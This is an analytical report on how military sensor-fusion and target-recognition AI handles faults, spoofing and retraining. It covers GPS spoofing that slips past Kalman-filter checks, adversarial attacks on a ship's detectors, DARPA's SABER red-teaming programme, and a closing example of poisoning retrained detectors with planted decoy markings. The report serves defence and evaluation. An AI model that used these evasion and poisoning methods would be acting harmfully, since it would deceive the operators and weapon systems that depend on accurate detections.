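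With only the camera, the score rose from 1.1 to 20.0, which is still poor. UniBEV, another network, reached 35. On clean data, the modified network did slightly better on average precision but slightly worse on the broader detection score, at 69.7 instead of 70.3.

Withholding sensors during training helps much less with corrupted data. Across five kinds of corruption, including fog and misalignment, it raised the share of clean performance that the network kept from 74.9% to only 76.8%. Mohan and colleagues' table supports this, since training with a missing camera still left three networks 4 to 5 points below lidar alone. Those three also scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower on clean data than their published versions, though retraining alone can shift a network's score by that much.

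#### Weighting each sensor by its uncertainty

UP-Fuse estimates how far it can rely on each part of the camera image:

1. During training, the software makes a damaged copy of an image, for example by darkening it, adding fog or blanking it out.
2. It runs both versions through the same camera encoder and measures the distance, d, between the two sets of features at each location.
3. A small additional network learns to predict d from the damaged copy alone.
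4. In use, the system multiplies the camera features at each location by exp(−d) and adds the result to the lidar features.

The camera features keep 90% of their strength when the predicted d is 0.1 and 5% when it is 3. Glare in one corner of the image therefore has little effect, while the rest of the image still contributes.

The weighting also solved a problem caused by the damaged images. When Mohan and colleagues added these images to the training without the weighting, the score on clean data fell from 79.6 to 78.9 because the network relied too little on the camera. With the weighting, the score rose to 80.7. A version of IAL with its own training method still scored higher than UP-Fuse on clean data, at 82.3.

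UP-Fuse handles only camera faults. It uses lidar distances to work out where each pixel belongs in the scene, so bad lidar data could cause a common-mode failure by misplacing the camera features as well.

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a network that weights camera and lidar data according to their estimated uncertainty. They used a driving simulator, where the driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions such as running red lights. The network scored 42.6 with camera faults, 44.9 with lidar faults and 38.2 with both. TransFuser, an established network without this weighting, scored 32.1, 36.4 and 24.5.

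These gains are less certain than they look, because scores varied by about 5 to 7 points between runs and each test had only three runs. The comparison also covers only runs with faults, so it doesn't measure any loss in performance on clean data.

In the same experiment, with the camera corrupted, a network that gave both sensors equal weight scored lower (14.7) than a camera-only network (18.4). The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that fusion again did worse than one sensor. The camera-only network also appears to have used the corrupted images, so the result does not compare fusion with the uncorrupted sensor alone.

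Tao and colleagues' network weights the camera and lidar with shares that add up to 100%. When both sensors were faulty, the camera's share rose as the lidar's fell, although the camera was also getting worse. Such shares can show which sensor is better but not whether either is good enough, so the researchers added a separate estimate of overall uncertainty, which could be used to warn a safety system.

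This kind of weighting can adapt very quickly because the network recalculates the weights for every frame, which it processes in 34 milliseconds. A system that compares two sensors' readings may need hundreds of readings to detect a moderate fault, whereas a network can detect familiar damage in a single image. However, it can miss unfamiliar damage. When the researchers shifted the colours of the image, the estimated uncertainty rose by only about 10%, while other faults at least tripled it.

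#### Routing between specialised sub-networks

Moughnieh, Ghaddar and colleagues (2026), in *ADM-Fusion*, describe a network that estimates a vehicle's own movement from a camera, lidar, radar and motion sensors. Each sensor has its own sub-network, or expert. A router compares the features from all the sensors and gives each sensor a score, and the system converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

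weight of a sensor = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all sensors

It then adds the experts' outputs in those proportions. With two sensors, a score of 2 for the camera and 1 for the lidar gives weights of 73% and 27%. If the camera's score drops to −1, the weights become 12% and 88%. A router can end up using only one expert, which leaves the others with little training, so the researchers added a penalty for using the experts unequally.

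MoME applies routing to detection. It sends each possible object to a camera expert, a lidar expert or one that uses both. Across six kinds of sensor failure, it kept about 80% of its clean score, the best result among the established networks in Thai and colleagues' comparison. None of those networks had a higher clean score than MoME's 71.2. SparseFusion had nearly the same clean score but found nothing without lidar. The two networks differ in many other ways, so routing may not explain the whole gap.

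MoME's clearest drawback is its processing time, which was about 250 milliseconds per frame on Thai and colleagues' hardware. In that time, a jet flying at 300 knots covers nearly 40 metres.

#### Repairing features before fusion

Thai and colleagues' method corrects damaged features before the network merges them. The existing detector stays fixed, and small repair networks at the points where fusion reads each sensor's features calculate a correction. For the camera,

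repaired features = original features + scale × correction

The scale starts at zero, so the detector initially behaves as before. The researchers then feed it corrupted examples and adjust only the repair networks and their scales to reduce the detector's errors. The repair networks therefore learn corrections that improve detection, but these may not make the features resemble those of a clean image. For lidar, the software builds several alternative versions of the features and adds a weighted mixture of their differences from the original.

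The largest gains were in bad weather. Adding repair to a detector called Focals Conv-F raised its score from 34.6 to 54.7 in simulated snow and from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain. The full method added 3.5 milliseconds to a processing time of 43.5 milliseconds. On KITTI data, RoboFusion, a separately trained system, still had a higher average score under corruption, at 81.7 compared with 77.0.

Repair helped MoME much less. It raised MoME's average score across six sensor failures from 57.0 to 57.5, but lowered its score on clean data from 71.2 to 70.7. MoME's score also fell slightly when all lidar data was missing, because there was nothing to repair.

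The MoME results also show why a ratio should be reported with the scores behind it. On the broader detection score, the share of clean performance that MoME kept rose from 85.9% to 86.3%, mostly because its clean score was lower. Its score with the faults hardly changed, from 63.22 to 63.26.

*Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion* (Roheda, Krim and Riggan, 2019) presents an older approach, developed for surveillance, that reconstructs a damaged sensor's features from the other sensors. Each sensor's network estimates a shared description of the scene. If one estimate deviates, the system treats that sensor as damaged and rebuilds its features from the shared description.

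Rebuilding a missing sensor's features can keep a classifier running when it expects input from every sensor, but the rebuilt features contain no new observations. A system that treats them as independent evidence counts the same observations more than once.

### Limits for defence

These experiments show how learned fusion can fail, but they cannot be used to predict how often a military system would fail. Most use road scenes, where the objects are mainly nearby cars, pedestrians and street furniture. Military targets are often far away, camouflaged or of a type that rarely appears in training data. A warship or an air-defence battery relies mainly on radar, identification signals and data links, which have different faults from cameras and lidar. Lidar may also be unsuitable for a unit that is trying to hide, because the laser pulses can reveal the unit's position.

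Little comparable data from military sensors is public, so outsiders cannot easily repeat these tests on the equipment armed forces use. Roheda and colleagues' work on surveillance sensors is closer to defence, but it is from 2019, and how current networks would perform remains uncertain.

Most of the faults were simulated and random, and many of the remedies were trained on the same general kinds of damage they were later tested on. An enemy would look for a fault that the network does not recognise. The weak response to shifted colours in Tao and colleagues' experiment suggests that such faults exist. Deliberate deception could be even harder to counter, because a convincing false signal may show no damage, and a network that weights sensors by visible damage would then give it full weight.

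The tests also provide little evidence of how fast a system recovers. In Tao and colleagues' simulator, each fault was present in every frame of the route, and most of the other experiments measured accuracy but not how quickly the system responded to a new fault. A battlefield sensor may fail suddenly, recover and fail again. A network that recalculates its weights in every frame should respond quickly, but its tracks may still contain errors from the frames before it responded.

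## False signals: satellite navigation and a maritime experiment

Most of the faults in the camera and lidar experiments were random. An opponent chooses which sensor to interfere with, when, and what false reading to supply, and ordinary failure statistics do not account for this. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once one time in 10,000. But an opponent who can disrupt both will do so at the same moment, so the chance of a double failure is the chance of an attack.

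Averaging also stops helping. The average of 100 readings with independent random errors of 10 m has an error of about 1 m, but if someone shifts all 100 readings by 10 m in the same direction, the average is off by 10 m.

The people using a system may not know whether they face a fault or an attack. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study of five scenarios for the British Foreign Office, found that this uncertainty creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. For example, a commander who mistakes a broken receiver for enemy interference could respond to an attack that never happened.

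### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation systems, such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS), work by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. Radio waves travel about 300 m in a microsecond, so a receiver can use the signal's delay to estimate its distance from the satellite. With signals from at least four satellites, it can calculate its position in three dimensions and the error in its own clock.

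Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach a receiver because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a transmitter 20 km away arrives a million times stronger than one sent at the same power from a satellite. Airline and ship crews have reported interference around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean in recent years.

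Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver gives a poor position or none at all. Spoofing supplies imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a false position or time while it appears to work normally.

Jamming is usually easier to handle, because the loss is obvious. The vehicle can then navigate by its motion sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal. Their errors build up, however. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount, the position error grows with the square of time:

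position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An acceleration error of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 1.8 m after one minute and 180 m after ten.

Combining more kinds of sensor slows this drift. *Ultra-Fusion* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates a vehicle's path from whatever is available among cameras, lidar, motion sensors, wheel rotation and satellite navigation. The software looks for the path that best fits all the measurements from a short recent period, and gives less weight, or none, to any sensor whose data look poor. It is meant to handle faults such as bad light, slipping wheels and lost satellite signals, not deliberate deception.

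Spoofing can also cause a common-mode failure in sensors that don't use satellite signals. If a ship's own position is wrong by 500 m, every radar contact it places on a map is off by the same 500 m, so comparing the contacts with one another doesn't reveal the error. A false time also misplaces moving objects. If the time on a report is off by one second, a jet flying at 300 knots is misplaced by about 150 m.

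### How a Kalman filter checks a reading

Many navigation and tracking systems combine their measurements with a Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who published it in 1960. The filter repeats three steps. In this example, it estimates how far a boat has travelled along a straight channel, using one satellite reading per second.

1. Predict. The last estimate was 1,000 m, with an error of 2.4 m, and the boat is moving at 10 m/s. The filter predicts 1,010 m. Waves and steering could add 3.2 m of unpredicted movement, so the prediction has an error of √(2.4² + 3.2²), or 4 m.
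2. Compare. The satellite reading is 1,015 m, with an error of 3 m. It differs from the prediction by 5 m. The expected size of that difference is √(4² + 3²), which is also 5 m.
3. Correct. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The share, called the gain, is 4²/(4² + 3²), or 0.64, so the new estimate is 1,013.2 m. Its error is 2.4 m again, and the cycle repeats.

The gain is simply the reading's inverse-variance weight.

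A consistency check fits between the second and third steps. The filter rejects any reading that differs from the prediction by more than a set multiple of the expected difference, commonly three:

accept if |reading − prediction| ≤ 3 × expected difference

The limit here is 15 m. If the next reading were 100 m too high, the filter would reject it and keep its prediction. Without the check, it would move its estimate by 64 m. The check also rejects some genuine readings, but this does little harm. If errors follow the normal distribution, it rejects about one genuine reading in 370, or one every six minutes, and another reading arrives a second later.

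The check weakens if the false readings continue. Each rejection leaves the filter relying on an older estimate, so its uncertainty grows and the limit widens. In this example the limit reaches 100 m after 107 rejections, a little under two minutes, and the filter then accepts readings that are 100 m out. A designer could fix the limit at 15 m, but then the filter might reject correct readings indefinitely after the boat swerved unexpectedly. A safer design raises an alarm after a run of rejections and accepts the satellite position again only when another source confirms it.

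### Small errors that persist

Suppose every reading is off by an extra 2.5 m, half the expected difference. This offset is a sixth of the limit, so a reading fails the check only when its random error is also large. The rejection rate rises from 0.27% to just 0.64%, and a run of 36 such readings has about a four in five chance of passing without a rejection.

Averaging makes the offset visible. The average of n independent differences has a standard error, or typical random error, of the expected difference divided by √n. For 36 differences that is 5/6, or about 0.83 m, so an offset of 2.5 m is three standard errors from zero. The general formula is

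readings needed = (3 × expected difference / offset)²

| Constant offset | Share of the expected difference | Readings needed | Time at one reading a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 3 | 1 | 1 second |
| 5 m | 1 | 9 | 9 seconds |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 | 36 | 36 seconds |
| 1.25 m | 0.25 | 144 | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.5 m | 0.1 | 900 | 15 minutes |

Halving the offset quadruples the time needed to detect it. These figures are also optimistic because they place the expected average exactly at the alarm limit, where random error keeps the measured average below the limit half the time. Detecting the 2.5 m offset with 98% probability takes 100 readings.

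Satellite errors are also correlated from one second to the next, because some of their causes, such as conditions in the upper atmosphere, change slowly. If the correlation between consecutive errors is 0.9, 36 readings contain about as much information as two independent ones. The test then needs about 680 readings, which take more than 11 minutes.

The calculation also assumes a fixed reference point, but a Kalman filter's prediction moves. After the first offset reading, the filter shifts its estimate by 64% of the 2.5 m, so the next difference between reading and prediction averages only 0.9 m, and the one after that about 0.3 m. Over 36 readings the mean difference is 0.11 m, or 0.13 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from zero. The filter's position is then wrong by 2.5 m, but its records look normal.

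Detecting a false signal therefore requires a reference that the suspect readings have not already corrected. A ship might use radar to measure its distance from a charted lighthouse. If the chart is wrong by 2 m, though, averaging will reveal that error as readily as it would reveal a false signal. Motion sensors can serve as a reference for a short time, but their drift of 180 m in ten minutes would hide any small offset that built up over that period.

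A ship must also check its satellite position against a source that the opponent cannot control. A second satellite receiver on the same mast would pick up the same false signals and give the same wrong position.

### The 2025 maritime experiment

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested how well comparing data sources protects a ship's AI against deception. Between 2022 and 2024, they used an uncrewed boat off Plymouth, in south-west England, to collect data from a radar, a camera and the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Ships use AIS to broadcast their identity, position and size by radio, but the system is unsecured, so a receiver cannot be sure that a broadcast is genuine.

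For each source, the researchers trained a version of YOLOv8, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images. Each detector gave every contact a confidence between 0 and 1. Their system then made three checks:

- presence: whether other sources that ought to detect the object do so;
- position: whether the sources place it in the same spot, allowing for error;
- metadata: whether the size of the radar echo fits the dimensions in the AIS broadcast, which would expose a buoy posing as an oil tanker.

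Each check raises a contact's confidence score by a fixed amount if the contact passes and lowers it by the same amount if the contact fails. The score stays between 0 and 1. If every amount is 0.3, a contact that starts at 0.6 and fails all three checks drops to 0, while one that passes only one check ends at 0.3. The developer chooses the amounts, so the score is not a probability. The system keeps doubtful contacts on the display and leaves the decision to the operator.

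The baseline used the same detectors without the checks. The main measure, which the researchers call loss, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. For example, a confidence of 0.7 in a ship that does not exist gives a loss of 0.49.

| Test | Source under attack | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Change |
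|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0.171 | 0.121 | −29% |
| Altered pixels | Radar and AIS | 0.499 | 0.323 | −35% |
| Misleading pattern in the image | Camera | 0.254 | 0.000 | −100% |
| One false signal | Radar or AIS | 0.513 | 0.000 | −100% |
| Three false signals | Radar and AIS | 0.645 | 0.514 | −20% |
| Five false signals | Radar and AIS | 0.622 | 0.444 | −29% |

The checks removed all the loss when the attack affected one source and about a fifth to a third when it affected two. The paper's headline figure for spoofing, a reduction of up to 100%, comes from scenes with a single false signal. With three false signals, the system's average confidence in nonexistent contacts was still 69%, compared with 80% for the detectors alone.

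Walter and colleagues suggest that more false signals give the checks more information. That fits the improvement from three signals to five, but not the sharp rise in loss from one to three. That rise may occur because several false radar and AIS contacts can seem to confirm one another, while a single false contact has nothing to match.

The system also drew radar, AIS and camera data in a single image, which all three detectors used as input. Anyone able to alter that image could influence more than one detector at once, which is a common-mode failure even though the sensors are separate.

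Simply compressing the image as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, worked better against altered pixels than the checks did, cutting the loss by 61%. But its results varied more from scene to scene, and it does not protect against false AIS or radar signals. Compression can also erase a distant boat, which may occupy only a few pixels. Retraining the camera detector on examples of the misleading patterns reduced the loss from those patterns by only 22%. Compression and cross-checking address different weaknesses, so a ship could use both.

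The attack tests measured confidence in false contacts, but a navy also has to worry about real contacts that a system rejects. A small wooden boat may have a weak radar echo and no AIS, and a warship may switch its AIS off. The test without attacks hints at this problem. The checks reduced the average loss on genuine contacts, but the spread of the scores implies that confidence in at least one case fell to 0.23 or lower, below the detectors' threshold of 0.3 for reporting a contact.

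The system relies on the assumption that false radar signals are very difficult to produce. This is plausible for a smuggler with an AIS transmitter, but much less so for a navy with electronic-warfare equipment. The evidence also comes from only one boat in one stretch of water. The checks nearly tripled the processing time, from about 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, though a ship at 15 knots travels only about 2 m in 0.28 seconds.

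### Do more sensors give an opponent more ways in?

Each extra sensor adds a receiver, software and a data link, any of which an opponent might interfere with. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, a programme manager at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), says that security work has focused too much on the AI model, when an opponent could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the communication links or the data used in development.

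Whether an extra entry point matters depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose an opponent has an independent 10% chance of controlling each of three sensors, which otherwise work perfectly. The table compares four rules for accepting that an object is present.

| Rule | Chance that the opponent can create a false contact | Chance that the opponent can hide a real one |
|---|---|---|
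| One sensor, used alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three sensors is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The objection is correct for a system that accepts a contact from any sensor, since adding two sensors nearly triples the chance of a false contact. Requiring all three to agree solves that problem but makes it just as easy to hide a real object. A two-out-of-three rule is better than a single sensor at both rejecting false contacts and detecting real objects.

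These advantages shrink if the sensors share a weak point. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the opponent can reach all three through the same network. The chance of a false contact under the strictest rule then rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Adding a fourth sensor to that network would give the opponent another entry point and provide little extra protection.

Weighting can also give one false source too much influence. If a genuine reading has an error of 10 m and a false one comes with a claimed error of 1 m, inverse-variance weighting gives the false reading 99% of the weight. Designers can avoid this by capping any single source's share and by estimating its accuracy from its past agreement with other sources, rather than from the accuracy it reports. But a cap also limits the influence of a sensor that really is that precise.

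### DARPA's SABER programme

Bastian runs Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a DARPA programme building a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack military AI in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. An attack that succeeds there may fail outdoors, where the light, distance and viewing angle keep changing. For this reason, DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

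The programme covers ground vehicles and aircraft that drive or fly themselves and that the military could deploy within one to three years. It therefore includes systems not yet in service. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out several conditions for the exercises:

- The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, even if defeating one would be easier.
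- It receives different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none, so that the exercises show how much an opponent's knowledge matters.
- Its success depends on how far it degrades both the system and the decisions of the person supervising it.
- The exercises also examine whether attacks go unnoticed.

Testing several sensors together should show whether fusion still helps when an opponent is trying to defeat all of them. The maritime experiment could only partly test this. But an exercise cannot show how often a real enemy would succeed, because that depends on the enemy's equipment, knowledge and opportunities. The programme assesses vulnerabilities and does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' operators.

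SABER was in its early stages in 2026. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). HigherGov, a website that compiles government contract data, lists 51 bids and a contract end date of 31 January 2028. A similar site, BidPulsar, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attack techniques and take part in field tests.

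Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the programme would begin with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and then a similar series with drones. Counting from February 2026, the ground exercises would run until about the end of February 2027 and the drone exercises until late that year. Outsiders may learn little from the exercises, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

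## Retraining target detectors for new conditions

In 2021 a US Air Force general disclosed that an experimental program for recognising missiles had been right about 25% of the time in a test, although its stated confidence was 90%. It failed without any enemy interference because its training data had not covered what it was shown, a problem called distribution shift. Retraining can fix this, but it takes time and produces an untested model.

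### The Air Force result of 2021

In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the Air Force staff, described a program that first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with an angled view. It then had to search for several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. A missile on its launcher has a distinctive outline from the side, but from above it may look like little more than a narrow bar.

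The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from the result which change hurt performance. Simpson blamed the training data. The article also cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who calls such systems brittle because they cannot handle conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

The 90% was the program's own confidence, not an accuracy that testers had measured. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Many neural networks calculate confidence by giving each possible answer a score and comparing the scores:

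confidence in "missile" = exp(missile score) / (exp(missile score) + exp(other score))

Scores of 3.2 for "missile" and 1.0 for "other" give a confidence of 90%. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores and doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training images. An unfamiliar object can therefore produce a wide gap and a high confidence. It is not publicly known whether the Air Force program calculated its confidence this way.

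False confidence does more harm in a system that combines sensors. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a missile, while an accuracy of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so the program overstated the odds by a factor of 27. If a second sensor supplies evidence that is five times as probable when there is no missile, the fused probability of a missile should be about 6%, but a system that used the program's 90% would calculate 64%.

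Engineers can correct a detector's confidence sooner than they can improve its accuracy. They need only a modest number of labelled images from the new setting to find that its detections there are right 25% of the time, and the fusion software can then use that figure in place of 90%. The detector is still inaccurate, but the fusion software no longer overestimates how likely its detections are to be right.

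The published account does not give the program's accuracy in its original setting, the number of images in the test, or how its errors were split between missed missiles and false alarms. If the program got five of 20 images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%. If it got 500 of 2,000 right, the range would be about 23% to 27%. Simpson did not think the result meant the Air Force should give up on using AI to detect targets.

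### Maven's accuracy in unfamiliar places

The figure of about 60% for Maven's object recognition comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, human analysts scored 84% in the same data, and Maven scored below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Two accounts of Maven's first year give figures that seem to conflict, but both could be true if they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. If drone footage shows 100 vehicles and the software finds 80 of them but also labels 100 bushes as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, and 56% of its detections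 are wrong.

Manson's book also shows that accuracy depended heavily on the background. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review, reports that the models' success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets.

Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre. If an area of 100 square kilometres contained 50 real vehicles and the software found 60% of them, an analyst would receive 30 correct detections and 1,000 false ones, so only about 3% would be real. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours, a workload that the 60% detection rate doesn't measure.

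Newer figures are hard to find. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, names "high accuracy" as an aim in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number. The older figures may understate what current models can do. Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) now need fewer labelled examples and carry over better to new sensors and surroundings. Without a published test on military imagery, outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement is.

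### How Project AMMO retrains mine detectors

The US Navy uses uncrewed underwater vehicles to search for mines with sonar, which builds an image from the echoes of sound pulses. A mine on a sandy seabed may appear as a bright spot with a shadow behind it, but a rock may look the same. Latent AI, a Navy supplier, quotes an official who says the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, so the AI has to adapt to each, and to changes in an enemy's tactics.

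In 2022 the Navy began working on this with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Verdict reports that the Navy was concerned that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. The resulting project, Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations (AMMO), combines software from five companies. DIU's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry for one of them, lists what the Navy needed. With labelling added, since retraining normally depends on it, the cycle looks like this:

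1. Monitor the detector in use for signs that its data or results have changed.
2. Collect the sonar data from the vehicles.
3. Label the images. Arize's software groups similar ones, which helps developers notice new kinds of target.
4. Retrain the model on the labelled images.
5. Compile it, which means converting it to run on the vehicle's own processor.
6. Check that it works.
7. Load it onto the vehicles and start monitoring again.

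Some of these steps are slow for physical reasons. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and underwater sound links carry little data. Sending 10 gigabytes of sonar data over a link of 5,000 bits a second would take about 185 days, so a crew usually has to recover the vehicle to get the data. The order of steps 5 and 6 matters because compiling often rounds a model's weights to save memory, which can change its results. Testers therefore need to check the compiled version.

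Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports the project's main claim, that at an exercise in autumn 2023 the Navy cut the time for an update by 97%, from six months to a few days. A 97% cut would leave about five and a half days. A Navy officer quoted by Domino Data Lab, another supplier, said that during the exercise the team collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operator.

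The supplier later made a bigger claim. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* reports that retraining time fell from 12 months to six days and deployment time from six months to six days. It is unclear whether both figures refer to the same six days, and the company has a stake in the result.

Shorter update times would be valuable. If an enemy changes its mines or decoys every 30 days, a detector that takes six months to update is always out of date, while one that takes six days is out of date a fifth of the time. But a short update time does not show that the new detector finds more mines. Retraining also cannot supply detail that the sonar never recorded. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish dissertation, describes a study of sonar images in which models failed because the sensor data were poor.

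### Updates during the war in Ukraine

American forces retrained Maven's models under pressure after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. A targeting cell in Europe gathered more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the models overnight. This retraining was only part of about three months' work. According to Kraus, the unit was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine by May, after it had resolved some early technical difficulties.

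West, Keene and colleagues give a second-hand account of retraining in Ukraine in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army. In mid-2022, Russian forces introduced camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on small drones. Soldiers sent images of the new patterns to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model and issued a software patch within days, allowing the drones to find Russian positions again.

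These are single episodes, so they do not show how often Ukrainian drone makers usually change their software. They are also not directly comparable, because the American models ran on servers, where a new version can replace the old one immediately, while the volunteers had to get theirs onto drones in the field.

Fast updates have not solved camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it more useful in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet has a human operator make the final decision to strike.

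Retraining may not help a detector find well-hidden vehicles, because the training images come from vehicles that somebody has already found. If a new net hides nine vehicles out of ten, engineers can collect images of only the tenth. Its crew may have put the net up badly, in which case the retrained model gets better at finding badly hidden vehicles.

Installing a model can be harder than training it. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones the United States was developing for a possible war with China. Algorithms arrived late, each type of drone needed its own integration, and some manufacturers preferred their own software. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson adds that spray on a small boat's lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. More images of the enemy's fleet could solve that problem only if some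 were taken through a wet lens.

### What can go wrong in a quick update

#### Too few labelled examples

Training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At one minute per image, labelling them would take 167 hours, or about two working days for a team of ten. Finding the images may take longer. When Maven's engineers wanted to detect submarines, they learned that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

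Classification rules also slow retraining. Pierson writes that they routinely keep developers from the data they need. She adds that an intelligence analyst may only need to recognise a tank, while choosing a target may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, which takes much more detailed labels.

Software can reduce the searching. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* interviews Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells software for training models near the front. His system picks out the images most likely to improve a model, such as those it classifies with low confidence, and a person labels them. Selecting images by uncertainty misses errors that a detector makes with high confidence, as the one in the Air Force test did. Adding some randomly chosen images helps catch these errors.

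Developers can also generate artificial images from real ones, for example by depicting a known missile from a new angle. These images help with changes developers can foresee, but they do not show what an enemy's new camouflage looks like.

A shortage of examples makes a new model hard to test as well as train. If a detector makes no mistakes on 20 independent test images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing it on the training images would make the result look better without providing new evidence.

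#### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for old and new tasks. If all the new examples show tanks in snow, nothing in the training penalises a change that makes the network worse at detecting them in the desert.

A model with a single weight, w, shows how this happens. Suppose the old examples fit best when w is 2 and the new ones when w is 6, and the error on each group is the squared distance from its best value. Training on the new examples alone moves w to 6. The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples into the new training. If old examples make up a share r of the mixture, the lowest total error is at

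w = 2r + 6(1 − r)

| Share of old examples | Weight after training | Error on old examples | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 9 |

No single setting of this model works well for both groups. A real network has millions of weights, and training can often find values that work for both, but only if the training data includes both groups.

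The choice of old examples also affects which skills the detector keeps. If snow appeared in 1% of the original images, a random selection of 500 would contain about five snow scenes, too few to preserve the detector's ability to find targets in snow. A better selection takes a fixed number from each kind of terrain, sensor and target. It should also leave out records known to be wrong or obsolete, because rehearsing them would preserve old mistakes.

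An average score can hide forgetting. Suppose a detector finds 90% of tanks in the desert and 40% in snow. After retraining, it finds 60% in the desert and 85% in snow. In a test with nine snow scenes for every desert scene, its average score rises from 45% to 82.5%, although it now misses four times as many tanks in the desert.

An alternative is to keep a separate model for each region, so that retraining one does not affect the others. A mine-hunting vehicle could carry one detector for the Red Sea and another for Hawaii. This works when the vehicle's location determines which model it needs. It works less well when conditions change within a region, such as when it snows, because the system has to recognise the change before it can switch models.

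#### Training data planted by an opponent

When a target detector is retrained on battlefield data, the enemy can influence some of that data by choosing what to display. For example, an army could paint a yellow stripe on all its decoys. The opposing analysts would correctly label the decoys as harmless, and the retrained detector would learn that a yellow stripe means "not a target". The army could then paint the stripe on its real tanks so that the detector ignores them. Checking the labels would not reveal the trick, because every label was accurate.

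Small, fast updates are especially vulnerable to planted images. Planting 25 images gives an opponent control of 5% of an update that uses 500 new images, but the same 25 would make up only 0.025% of an original training set of 100,000. Rehearsal reduces the opponent's share but may not prevent the network from learning the stripe, because the old data contain no striped tanks to serve as counterexamples.

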